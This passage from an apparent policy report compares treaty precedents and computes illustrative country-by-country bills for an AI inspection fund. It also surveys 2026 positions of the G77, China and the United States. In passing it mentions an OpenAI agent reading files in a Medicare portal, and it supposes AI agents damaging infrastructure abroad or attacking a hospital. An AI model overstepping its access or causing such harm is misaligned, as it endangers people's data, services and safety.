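A privilege of this kind may still be worth granting. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. The treaty probably helped limit the spread, though American security guarantees to countries such as Japan and West Germany may have helped as much. It would also have been very hard to get the five to sign without the privilege.

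The bargain's weakness is that the non-nuclear states' duties began at once, while the duty to disarm has no timetable. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer use its possible expiry to bargain. A latecomer should therefore ask the pioneer for a duty with a deadline in exchange for accepting a cap. For example, the pioneer could be required to retire its largest models within five years, and if it didn't, the latecomer's limit would rise to match them. Raising the limit would make the world less safe, so the pioneer might doubt that anyone would carry out the penalty.

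### Ten more years to give up CFCs

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 controls chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs then common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay the controls for ten years if its yearly consumption of the main chemicals was below 0.3 kilograms a head. The United States was using more than a kilogram a head. A country could qualify on the date the protocol entered into force for it, or at any later time until 1 January 1999.

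A state could therefore qualify for an exemption if its current use was low, and its total past use did not count. The negotiators did not add up the CFCs that each country had released since the 1930s, although CFCs stay in the air for decades. They took current consumption as a rough sign of who had caused the problem and who still needed refrigerators.

The threshold of 0.3 kilograms a head allowed populous countries to use large amounts. China had about 1.1 billion people, so it could have used around 330,000 tonnes a year, about as much as the United States used in 1986, and kept its exemption. China and India stayed out at first and wanted help with the costs. In 1990 the parties agreed to set up a fund, with $160 million for its first three years and up to $80 million more if those two countries joined. Both joined soon afterwards. The richer parties pay into the fund according to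 the UN scale, and developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs it.

Most developed countries stopped using CFCs in 1996 and developing countries in 2010, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. But some producers cheated. Scientists noticed new emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, and traced a large part of them to eastern China. The emissions then fell again.

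A grace period works for CFCs because each extra tonne does a little more damage, and a country starting from almost nothing can't do much harm in ten years. With frontier AI, a single system could do the damage, and even the two-year exemption in the earlier example was long enough for a latecomer to build it. A per-person threshold would be just as unsuitable. At one advanced chip per thousand people, India could have 1.4 million chips, far more than anyone needs to train a frontier model.

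Grace periods make more sense for the treaty's administrative duties and budget contributions, because they would not let anyone train a dangerous model. The poor bystander could have ten years to set up an office to receive inspectors, and a latecomer could pay a reduced share of the budget for its first five years.

AI negotiators could also copy the Montreal Protocol's rule for changing its schedules. If the parties can't reach consensus, they can speed up the phase-out of chemicals already under control by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of both developed and developing countries. The change then binds every party without new ratifications. Ratification can be slow, as it was for Kyoto's second round.

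### Falling satellites and damaged reactors

On 24 January 1978, a Soviet satellite carrying a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a large area. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space objects cause on the ground, so Canada didn't have to prove Soviet carelessness. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay 3 million dollars, without admitting liability.

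The Soviet Union had also been the first country to put a satellite into orbit, but that does not affect liability under the convention. A launching state pays for damage caused by its own objects, regardless of when it entered spaceflight, and states whose research made the rocket possible pay nothing. If an AI treaty followed this model, the latecomer would pay the whole bill for the power cut, as it would under channelling.

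The convention treats a state as a launching state if it launches the object, arranges the launch, or has its territory or facility used for the launch. If more than one state qualifies, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the states settle their shares among themselves. This rule would suit AI quite well, because an American firm might train a model in a Norwegian data centre for a customer in the Gulf, and the victim shouldn't have to work out which of the three governments is to blame. The convention's definition of damage would fit less well, because it covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property. The OpenAI agent that read files in the Medicare portal might not have caused "damage" in this sense.

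The Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 make the operator of a nuclear power station solely liable for accidents, even if it was not at fault, and require it to have insurance or other financial security. In exchange, its liability can usually be limited to a fixed sum, so victims of a large accident may lose more than the operator has to pay.

The Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which dates from 1997, tries to fill some of that gap, and its formula is unusually relevant. After a serious accident the member states contribute to a common fund. Leaving aside a cap on any one state's share, each state pays

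$$C_i=300\,u_i+\frac{r_i}{\sum_j r_j}\cdot 0.1\sum_j 300\,u_j$$

Here $u_i$ is the capacity of the state's reactors in megawatts of heat and $r_i$ is its percentage on the UN scale. The result is in special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's accounting unit, each worth roughly $1.40. If the members have a million megawatts between them, they owe 300 million units for their reactors and another 30 million divided according to the UN scale. A state with no reactors but a tenth of the members' combined UN percentages pays 3 million. A state with no reactors and the minimum UN rate pays nothing.

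Ten-elevenths of the fund therefore depends on present nuclear capacity and one-eleventh on ability to pay. The country that invented the reactor pays nothing extra for having done so. The formula would be easy to adapt to AI by counting chips instead of megawatts, and it is probably the best precedent for a mixed rule.

The case for a publicly financed fund is less clear for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* asks what would justify using public money to underwrite private technological risk when AI, unlike vaccination and renewable energy, doesn't clearly produce public goods. Governments could address this concern by collecting the money from AI firms in advance.

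Liability conventions also help only those whose governments have joined them. The Soviet Union belonged to neither the Paris nor the Vienna Convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid no compensation to the other countries where fallout landed. Much later, more than forty countries helped pay for a new steel shelter over the ruined reactor, at a cost of about €1.5 billion. Most of them had done nothing to cause the accident, but they contributed because they could afford to and wanted to prevent another leak.

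### The states that tested

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which entered into force in January 2021, contains one of the clearest historical duties in any arms treaty. Article 7(6) makes a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons responsible for giving affected members adequate assistance to help victims and clean up contaminated land. The article sets no baseline date, so it would cover a test in 1946. It also doesn't require fault, so an open-air test in the 1950s, when officials understood the dangers less well, would count the same as a later one.

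No state known to have used or tested a nuclear weapon has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union exploded more than 450 nuclear devices, has joined. Under Article 6, it must care for its own victims and deal with its own contaminated land. Other members in a position to help must do so, but Russia has no duty under the treaty because it hasn't joined.

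All five early nuclear testers joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which gave them a privileged status because of their past tests. None joined the nuclear ban treaty, whose Article 7(6) makes past testers responsible for helping to repair the harm. They would have refused to join even without that clause, because the treaty also requires them to give up their weapons. Still, an AI treaty with a strict repair duty could also fail to attract the pioneers, leaving poor bystander states committed to caring for their own victims.

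### What an AI treaty could borrow

In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) guides the interpretation of obligations under international environmental law but creates no new obligations by itself. The opinion could matter for carbon dioxide from the power stations that supply a data centre, but it doesn't cover an attack on a hospital by an AI model running there. Countries that came late to AI therefore can't use the opinion to bind the pioneers in AI treaty talks. Governments could choose to include CBDR in an AI treaty, but nothing in the opinion requires them to.

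The more general parts of the opinion are easier to apply to AI. The rules on dividing responsibility among several wrongdoing states apply outside environmental law, as the case between Congo and Uganda shows. So does the rule that a state has to pay for damage only if the causal link is sufficiently direct and certain. But these rules apply only when a state has breached an obligation, so for AI they would mostly matter for conduct after a treaty had created one.

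Several of the older treaties also relied on evidence that AI doesn't produce. Instruments can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent and a banned chemical in the air, and damage from a fallen satellite is easy to see. A training run leaves no comparable trace for foreign scientists to measure, although a very large data centre is hard to hide. An AI rule copied from one of these treaties would therefore need inspectors to gather much of the evidence that was available without them under the original.

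The UNFCCC's reporting requirement may be the most useful part to copy. When the Court said that each state's contribution could be measured, it noted that the convention had required parties to report information on their emissions since its adoption. Few of them are likely to have expected a court to cite those reports as evidence of responsibility 33 years later. An AI treaty could require states to record large training runs, released weights and serious incidents from its first day, even if the parties couldn't agree on how the records would be used. The records wouldn't settle what the pioneer owes for 2017, but a later conference could use them to base states' duties on what they did after signing.

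## What would each state owe under each principle, or under a mixture?

Suppose the parties to the inspection talks set up a $1 billion-a-year fund for AI inspection. The earlier examples used $600 million, but $1 billion makes the sums easier because each percentage point is worth $10 million. No government has proposed such a fund, so the bills below are only illustrative.

### Four bills for the same inspectors

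To measure past contribution, negotiators could start from Epoch AI's list of notable models. Epoch hand-picks models that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or are widely cited. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, counts the entries since 2014 for the 20 organisations with the most. Grouping those organisations by country gives a rough record of which countries did the pioneering work.

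Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China's six leading AI firms have about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so these eight firms can stand in for the AI market. Epoch also estimates that 72% of the AI computing power acquired since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China. The Indian news site ABP Live puts India's share of the world's computing power at 1.6% but does not name its source. The UN scale for 2025 to 2027 measures ability to pay.

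| Basis | Input | Arithmetic for the United States | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past contribution | 661 entries, 2014–25: 560 from American organisations, 84 from Chinese ones (including Hong Kong), 17 from Oxford | 560 ÷ 661 = 84.7% | Omits smaller contributors and probably counts joint models more than once |
| AI revenue | Chinese firms earn 10 for every 100 that OpenAI and Anthropic earn | 100 ÷ 110 = 90.9% | Omits Google and every other country |
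| Ability to pay | UN scale | 22.0% | None, though the scale has its own limits and discounts |
| Computing capacity | 72% United States, 10% China, 1.6% India | 72% | No separate figures for Britain or the United Arab Emirates (UAE) |

The yearly bills, in millions of dollars, would then be:

| State | Past contribution | AI revenue | UN scale | Computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 847 | 909 | 220 | 720 |
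| China | 127 | 91 | 200 | 100 |
| United Kingdom | 26 | No figure | 40 | In the rest |
| UAE | 0 | No figure | 6 | In the rest |
| India | 0 | No figure | 11 | 16 |
| Rest of the world | 0 | No figure | 523 | 164 |

The United States would owe between $220 million and $909 million depending on the measure, so it has more at stake in the choice than any other single state. China's bill would be highest under the UN scale. It would owe about $73 million a year less if duties followed past contribution, and $109 million less if they followed AI revenue. The rest of the world would pay more than half the fund under the UN scale, but at most about $164 million under the other measures.

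These sums are all small compared with the industry's revenue. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* cites an estimate that generative AI was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026. The whole fund would equal less than 0.6% of that.

### How much the gaps matter

The $26 million Britain would owe for past contribution is almost certainly too low, because Stanford HAI counts the work of DeepMind, the London company, under Google. If a quarter of Google's 191 entries came from London, Britain would have 65 entries and owe $98 million, and the American bill would fall to $775 million.

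Training computation might measure contribution better than a list of models does. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* adds up the training computation in Epoch's database and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all of it. Poleg splits a joint model equally between the countries involved, whereas Stanford HAI's national counts can credit the same model to several countries. But his total includes only models with an estimate of their training computation, and several leading American developers no longer disclose how they train their largest models. A treaty that based states' duties on published training figures would give firms another reason to withhold them.

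The revenue column has no British entry, but that doesn't mean Britain earns nothing from AI. According to The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion*, OpenAI and Anthropic take 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups. That leaves about $9 billion for the other 32, including ElevenLabs, a voice-software company with offices in London and New York that earns more than $500 million. Treating ElevenLabs as wholly British would give Britain about 0.6% of the group's revenue, or a bill of $6 million. (OpenAI and Anthropic also count sales through cloud platforms differently. That matters little for dividing the bill between countries, because both are American, but it would matter if the US government passed its bill on to them.)

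Emirati gains are harder to find because they come partly through shares. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026) reports that MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing doesn't show how much Gulf investors own, because none holds the 5% that would require disclosure. Existing investors expected a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, at which a 1% stake would be worth $15 billion.

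*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that chips in one country often serve customers in another, which makes it hard to assign duties by computing capacity. OpenAI and Oracle are among the American companies building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi. If duties depend on where the chips are, the UAE will owe money for American training runs. If duties depend on who uses them, inspectors will need the customer records of every cloud company.

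China shows how much this can change a bill:

- Counting chips by location gives China 10% of world capacity and a bill of $100 million.
- Counting by use might give it about 17%. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign computing supplies two-fifths of what China uses. If the 10% at home is the other three-fifths, the bill is about $167 million.
- Counting the number of chips instead of their power gives it 18%, because many of its chips are weak, and a bill of $180 million.

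Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, and customs records don't reliably capture smuggled chips. Inspectors could reduce these gaps by counting chips on site, but the parties would still have to decide which of the three counts to use.

### What a later baseline date would leave out

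A latecomer might want contributions to count from 2012, when the neural network AlexNet showed how well graphics chips could train image-recognition systems. It might settle for 2017, while a pioneer would probably prefer November 2023. If past contribution means the computing power a state has acquired since the baseline date, the choice of date makes little difference.

The reason is that computing capacity has grown so quickly. Luke Emberson of Epoch AI finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives a slower rate, 2.5 a year, for the computing power of the chips sold each quarter since 2024. At those rates, between 4% and 9% of the capacity in June 2026 already existed in November 2023. Capacity from before 2022 would be between 0.5% and 1.6% of the total, so even a badly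 wrong guess about who owned it would change the American bill by no more than about $12 million.

Moving the baseline from 2012 or 2017 to November 2023 would raise the American bill slightly, from about $720 million to between $724 million and $730 million, because it would leave out years when the United States had a smaller share of new capacity. Banyan Hill's *America's Stunning AI Advantage*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's figures, puts the American share at 60% to 63% a year from 2022 to 2024, 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026.

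The same reasoning works for anything that grows steadily. Suppose a yearly total multiplies by $g$ each year and the latest year's amount is $x$. The year before was $x/g$, the one before that $x/g^2$, and so on, so the all-time total is

$$x\left(1+\frac{1}{g}+\frac{1}{g^2}+\cdots\right)=\frac{xg}{g-1}$$

Dividing $x$ by this total gives the latest year's share, $1-1/g$. The share that is more than $k$ years old is $1/g^k$.

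| What is growing | Yearly growth, $g$ | Share from the latest year | Share more than three years old |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide emissions, roughly | 1.02 | 2% | 94% |
| AI chip sales since 2024, by computing power | 2.5 | 60% | 6% |
| Total AI computing capacity since 2022 | 3.3 | 70% | 3% |
| The largest training runs | 5 | 80% | 0.8% |

At 2% annual growth, half of the all-time total is more than 35 years old. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels roughly fits this pattern, since people have emitted about half of it since 1990. Moving a baseline date by twenty years in climate negotiations therefore affects a large part of what states owe. At fivefold annual growth, activity from more than three years ago makes up less than 1% of the total, so accepting responsibility for it would add very little to an AI pioneer's duties.

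Epoch's estimate of fivefold growth is for the largest training runs, though, and shouldn't be used for national totals, which also include small runs, failed experiments and the computing that serves customers. The rates of 2.5 and 3.3 are better guides, but they describe the whole world, and individual countries can differ a lot. Suppose a state did half of the world's AI computing until the end of 2020 and then stopped. With world growth of 2.5, it would owe only $2 million at the end of 2026. Many latecomers would think that far too little for a state that had once led the field.

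The treaty could also change the growth rate. If it reduced training to almost nothing, the cumulative total would stop growing, and the last year before the treaty would permanently make up 60% to 80% of it. A state whose firms rushed to finish enormous runs before the signing would owe more every year afterwards because of them. This would usefully deter such a rush, whereas a Kyoto-style cap rewards a rush in the baseline year with a larger allowance.

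### Counting firsts instead

History matters much more if negotiators count firsts, because each one counts just as much however large the field grows. Stanford HAI's yearly totals for notable models rise from 33 in 2014 to 95 in 2025, or about 10% a year. They add up to 802, so 2025 accounts for only 12%.

Some of these models broke little new ground, and a stricter count would include only breakthroughs. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer raised efficiency by a factor of 352 and DeepMind's 2022 training rule by a factor of 3.7. If the pioneers paid only for those two advances, in proportion to the logarithms of the factors, the United States would pay 82% of the fund, Britain would pay 18%, or $182 million, and China would pay nothing.

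| Baseline date | AI computing power left out | Notable models since 2014 left out | Who pays for the two breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Practically none | None | United States $818 million, Britain $182 million |
| 2017 | Probably less than 0.1% | 14% | The same |
| November 2023 | 4% to 9% | About 73% | Nobody |

The baseline date would also change how the bill is split between countries. For 2025, Stanford HAI counts 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. If only that year counted, the American bill for past contribution would fall from $847 million to about $562 million, and the Chinese bill would rise from $127 million to about $348 million. Part of this change comes from comparing a list of leading organisations with a list of countries, but China's recent gains are real. If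 China argued for counting firsts, it would want an early baseline date, whereas the date would hardly matter if computing power were the measure.

The claim that AI's history barely matters depends on the unit used to measure contribution. Computing power shows who has the chips but not who had the ideas. A count of firsts includes ideas, but a committee would have to decide what was a first and how much each one mattered. Giving the Transformer the same weight as the fortieth notable model of 2025 would be unreasonable, and dividing payments by logarithms of efficiency is precise but not obviously fair. Computing power is probably the better unit for a yearly inspection bill because it reflects the work inspectors have to do now, but it is a poor measure of who made frontier AI possible.

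### Averaging history and wealth

Negotiators who can't agree on one principle could average the two, as the Greenhouse Development Rights framework does for climate change. Paul Baer, Tom Athanasiou, Sivan Kartha and Eric Kemp-Benedict, of EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute, developed it in the 2000s. Its standard version sets a line at $7,500 a year per person, adjusted for local prices, to exclude the income people need to escape poverty. A country's capacity is the total income its people have above that line. Its responsibility is its emissions since 1990, excluding those from consumption below the line.

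A country's index is then a weighted sum of its share of the world's responsibility, $R_i$, and its share of the world's capacity, $C_i$:

$$RCI_i=w\,R_i+(1-w)\,C_i$$

The standard version weights the two equally, so $w$ is one half. Under the 2010 settings, the United States had 32% of the total and India had 0.8%.

The line applies to each person's income, not to the national average. Suppose nine in ten people in a country earn $2,500 a year and the tenth earns $27,500. The average is $5,000, but each of the richer people earns $20,000 above the line, so the country has some capacity to pay. Under the UN scale, which uses the average, everyone in that country would count as poor.

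An AI version could use the past-contribution column for responsibility and, as a rough substitute for capacity, the UN scale. The table below gives the results in millions of dollars. (Rounding stops the columns from adding up to exactly $1 billion.)

| State | Equal weights | Three-quarters on past contribution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 534 | 690 |
| China | 164 | 145 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 29 |
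| UAE | 3 | 1 |
| India | 6 | 3 |
| Rest of the world | 262 | 131 |

Each percentage point of weight moved from wealth to history costs the United States about $6.3 million. It saves China only $0.7 million, and most of the savings go to the rest of the world. Japan and Germany would therefore have more reason than China to care about the weights, because both pay a lot under the UN scale and neither has an organisation among the top 20.

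The weights are arbitrary. Arguments like Shue's and Caney's can show that both history and wealth matter, but not that history deserves 50% rather than 40%. Delegates would also know what each weight would cost them, so they would probably decide what they wanted to pay and then defend the weight that produced it. The UN scale's 80% discount and 22% limit are also arbitrary, yet governments have used the scale for decades. Arbitrary weights are tolerable if the parties fix them for several years instead of reopening them with every budget.

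How responsibility is measured can matter as much as how much weight it gets. Measuring it by computing power instead of notable models lowers the American bill at equal weights from $534 million to $470 million, about the same effect as moving ten percentage points of weight from history to wealth.

Multiplying the two shares instead of adding them would avoid charging rich states that contributed nothing, but it gives strange results. Once the products are rescaled to total $1 billion, the United States would owe $876 million, more than under either principle alone.

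A mixture might also charge a state twice if its AI firms made it rich, once for having built AI and again for the income AI brought. At present this hardly affects the United States, the largest payer, because the UN scale limits its share to 22% however much richer it becomes. Double charging could be a larger problem for a smaller economy that depended heavily on AI.

Adding present capability to the index as a third component would cause the more serious kind of double charging. If past contribution means accumulated computing power, the two figures are almost identical, since most of the chips anyone has ever bought are recent and still running. An index that weighted history, capability and wealth equally would then put two-thirds of its weight on chips. Negotiators who wanted to include all three would have to measure history in some other way, such as by counting the advances each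 state made first.

The nuclear compensation fund's formula avoids this by leaving out past contribution. It bases ten-elevenths of the total on capacity and one-eleventh on the UN scale, so the United States would owe about $675 million and China $109 million. Critics could object that the formula ignores the pioneer's early work, and that one-eleventh is as arbitrary as one half.

### A different basis for each duty

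The treaty could apply a different principle to each kind of duty instead of mixing them. Restraint would depend on a state's capability, funding on its wealth or gain, and repair on its past contribution.

For restraint, the treaty would list the states whose developers are above a danger threshold instead of assigning each state a percentage. The United States and China would be on the list today, and India and the UAE could be added later if their plans succeed. Epoch AI's database of computing clusters includes a site in Gujarat where Reliance, an Indian conglomerate, plans to use about 450,000 advanced Nvidia chips from 2027, although that number is a guess based on the planned power supply. It also includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 2030. Under a forecast clause, inspectors would visit both sites before a frontier training run began.

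Repair would be separate from the $1 billion. Suppose an American firm skips its safety tests and its agents do $300 million of damage abroad. If repair follows contribution, the United States pays all of it, in addition to its $220 million for inspections under the UN scale. If the parties use the equal-weight index for everything, the United States pays about $160 million of the damage, China pays $49 million and India pays nearly $2 million, though neither China nor India did anything wrong. A single index is therefore a bad way to pay for repair, because it makes other states pay for one firm's carelessness.

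In practice, the duties to repair and to prevent harm can overlap. After an attack on the poor bystander's power grid, engineers might install better control equipment for $100 million. If the parties call this repair, the state responsible for the attack pays the full cost. If they call it prevention, the fund pays, and the United States contributes $22 million under the UN scale. A treaty that set the basis for payment by type of duty would need to define each type clearly to avoid long disputes over how to classify expenses.

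Matching also leaves open the choice that affects payments most, which is whether funding should follow wealth or gain. The United States would owe $220 million based on wealth and $909 million based on gain. A weighted index is most useful for the funding duty, where nobody has a decisive argument for one basis and a compromise does little harm. Giving past contribution a tenth of the weight in that index would raise the American payment from $220 million to about $283 million.

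Without some such weight, the pioneer's history would matter only for repairs, and only when investigators could trace the damage to something it had done. If no such case arose, it would pay nothing for having started the race. The latecomer might accept this in return for lighter treatment elsewhere, but it would be giving up a fairly certain payment for an uncertain one.

The pioneer would face limits on training, a yearly payment and liability for damage. Each duty has its own reason, just as a driver has separate reasons to obey the speed limit, pay tax on the car and compensate anyone she runs into. The pioneer could fairly complain of being charged twice only if two duties covered the same cost, for example if the fund paid for a repair and the victim then claimed the full amount again from the pioneer.

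The largest burden might be income lost because of the treaty, which none of these tables include. If the treaty stopped a Chinese firm from training a model that would have earned it $20 billion, the loss would be a hundred times China's yearly payment under the UN scale. China could ask the parties to subtract the loss from its contribution, but they would have no good way to check it, and other states with promising models would soon claim losses too.

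## What are states asking for, and what would they accept?

These bills matter only if governments would agree to pay them. At the UN in 2026, campaign groups asked for unequal duties that reflect the past. The main bloc of developing countries asked for money and technology, but did not claim that anyone owed them this for starting early. The United States rejected global rules altogether.

### Cobalt, cheap labour and a request for CBDR

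In July 2026 two coalitions of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, asked governments to apply common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to international cooperation on AI. CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation, published their joint statement. They argue that poorer countries supply minerals, land, water and badly paid labour for training models, and that the rules on trade, tax and intellectual property then move wealth north. As redress, they want "global commitments" to pay for locally led AI infrastructure in the South. The Forum had already called CBDR a "ground norm" for AI governance in its May submission to the UN talks, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), again as redress for long-term extraction.

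This is a historical argument, but it differs from the latecomer's in the inspection talks. The coalitions base their case for CBDR on a complaint closer to Shue's about unfair advantage, not on published methods or a race between laboratories, and the money would be spent on building data centres in Africa rather than hiring inspectors. The argument would be hard to extend to inspections, because a company that underpaid the people who labelled its training data owes them wages, but that debt has nothing to do with how dangerous the finished model is.

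The argument wouldn't exempt China. The coalitions name both American and Chinese corporations, which they say control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity. They don't say which governments should pay, or in what proportions. They also want a moratorium on the sale and use of systems that pose a high risk to human rights, such as spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. The moratorium would bind every state equally.

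Governments have been more cautious. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, so it could easily have made the same argument as the coalitions. In September, its foreign minister told the Security Council that developing countries must not become mere users of technologies designed elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). In the remarks the newspaper quotes, she argued for a say in the rules and did not ask for compensation. The chair of that month's General Assembly debate said that 128 delegations had raised AI, up from five four years earlier.

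### What the G77 leaves out

The Group of 77 is a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that usually speaks at the UN with China. Uruguay delivered its *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026) in Geneva in July, at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every government. The group called AI "first and foremost, a development issue". It asked for permanent help with building expertise and institutions, technology transfer, voluntary financing, and respect for "policy space", a government's freedom to choose its own policies.

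The group gave three statements under the same title while governments were preparing for Geneva:

- On 13 January, G77 asked for finance, training and technology transfer, "in particular from developed to developing countries".
- On 8 April, G77 wanted the talks to cover a proposed Global Fund on AI, the energy and water that data centres use, critical minerals from the South, and the effects of "unilateral coercive measures", meaning mainly sanctions.
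- On 8 May, G77 complained that a few countries and corporations, "mainly from the North", control AI, and said that voluntary approaches alone can't deal with systemic risks.

None of the four statements mentions CBDR or historical responsibility. The January wording comes closest to unequal duties, but it distinguishes states by their level of development, which is closer to ability to pay than to historical responsibility. The April statement lists environmental harm as a topic for discussion but includes no request that anyone pay for it.

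The group's July request for voluntary money is in some tension with its May statement that voluntary approaches were not enough for safety. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had published a report in 2025 on voluntary ways to finance AI capacity-building, and he has since proposed about $3 billion for the Global Fund. One advantage of a voluntary fund is that donors needn't agree on why they are paying. One government can call its payment aid and another can call it investment, without either admitting that it owes anything. But donors can also give very little; the first payment to the Cali Fund was $1,000.

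The South Centre, a Geneva research body that developing countries set up, uses some of the vocabulary of CBDR without adopting the principle. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) describes governing AI as a "shared responsibility" but uses "differentiated" only for AI's effects on different countries. The South Centre goes further than the G77 on one point, since it wants technology transfer to be mandatory.

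The G77's silence is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Geneva meeting was for exchanging views, not negotiating who should pay for inspectors. In the pre-meeting consultations, which drew more than 1,500 written contributions, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first, according to Mediafax's *Semnal de alarmă la ONU*. A government that cares mostly about getting AI has little reason to work out who is responsible for its dangers.

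### China on both sides of the table

China is the G77's partner and also has some of the world's most advanced AI developers. A late 2025 report from the World Internet Conference shows how a Chinese-led group might deal with these two roles. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of an annual meeting started by the Chinese government. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University led the report, and contributors included staff from Alibaba Cloud and Tencent, so it isn't a statement by the Chinese government.

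The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) cites as precedents CBDR in the climate convention and the special treatment that developing countries get at the World Trade Organization. It would assign each state's duties by its current level of development, technological capacity and "governance foundation", which presumably means its laws and institutions. Leading developers would be responsible for assessing the risks of frontier models, regardless of when those developers started. The report therefore invokes CBDR but leaves out past contribution, much as Article 3(1) of the UNFCCC did in 1992.

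It also suggests ways to raise money for developing countries, including AI development funds, special bonds, debt relief for countries that meet agreed targets, and public-private pools to build computing centres. These would help poorer countries catch up, but they wouldn't pay for policing training runs.

China's proposals include a Global AI Governance Initiative, an action plan and a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In Geneva its ambassador, Jia Guide, called for the UN to be the main channel and for a focus on capacity-building. According to Xinhua's *中方代表在联合国人工智能治理全球对话首次会议上发言* (2026), he also defended "digital sovereignty", under which countries may choose their own AI products without having to take sides. This is a complaint about American pressure today, and it doesn't depend on who invented what. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026)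 reports that China is also not opposed to international oversight within the UN.

Oddly, China and the G77 haven't used the historical argument on AI, though they have pressed it on climate change for decades. They haven't explained why, so the reasons that follow are inferences.

Basing duties on past contribution would currently save China money. In the illustrative $1 billion fund, it would owe $127 million on that basis and $200 million under the UN scale, so having to pay doesn't explain any reluctance very well. But the saving might not last. If only the notable models of 2025 counted, China would owe about $348 million. A government that expects its laboratories to keep gaining has good reason not to establish a principle under which each advance increases what it owes.

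The World Internet Conference's three criteria would suit China better. China could accept a leading role in testing models because of its technological capacity, and still ask to pay less as a developing country.

Other G77 members, including India, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, are also trying to build large AI industries. If they argued that developing frontier AI creates duties to everyone else, they might soon have those duties themselves.

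The group's demand for technology is also hard to reconcile with the contributor-pays principle. In climate talks, poorer countries ask for solar panels, which are not the technology that caused the emissions. In AI, the technology they want is often the source of the risk. A government that asks American firms to share their models on fair terms can't easily also claim that publishing the Transformer was wrong. It could reply that access through a monitored server is much safer than releasing the weights, but that argument is about how to share AI in future, not whether past publication was wrong.

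*Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (Abungu, Malonza and Adan, 2023) argues that the stories countries promote about an issue can influence the rules. In climate talks, the countries of the South argued that moving away from fossil fuels would hold back their growth, and in patent disputes they argued that public health should come first. Both arguments influenced the rules. Abungu, Malonza and Adan ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial to their development. The G77's 2026 statements suggest that many of them have at least begun to think so. That view would make restraint duties harder to win support for in the South, whatever basis negotiators chose.

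### The pioneer that won't negotiate

The pioneer in the inspection talks wants duties to depend on capability, but the real United States has been much less cooperative. In February 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI, and he offered other countries American AI exports instead, according to The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reported that in June a State Department official promoted "innovation sovereignty", the idea that countries should concentrate on contributing to the next breakthrough in partnership with other free-market economies.

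Kratsios took the same position at the UN Security Council in September. News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) quotes him as calling the United States "the leader in frontier superintelligence" and urging each country to pass its own laws. (Donald Trump's government uses "superintelligence" for AI in general.) His objection covers every basis for a global duty, including capability. His description of his country as the leader may still help a latecomer, because a state that says this in public can hardly claim later that it lacks the capability.

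The American position on the danger of AI has been less consistent. Trump has called AI risks a hoax, yet VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that he said in November that "we have to watch it". It also reports that he opposes "globalist regulation". Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he said both he and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, wanted regulations, though he may have meant national ones.

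Meanwhile the two governments have been talking directly:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| September, trade talks | The two sides held their first dialogue on AI |
| Late September, Washington summit | They agreed to continue it and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 10–11 November | Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release |
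| 16 November | The US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips rented abroad |
| 19 November, Shenzhen | Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent |

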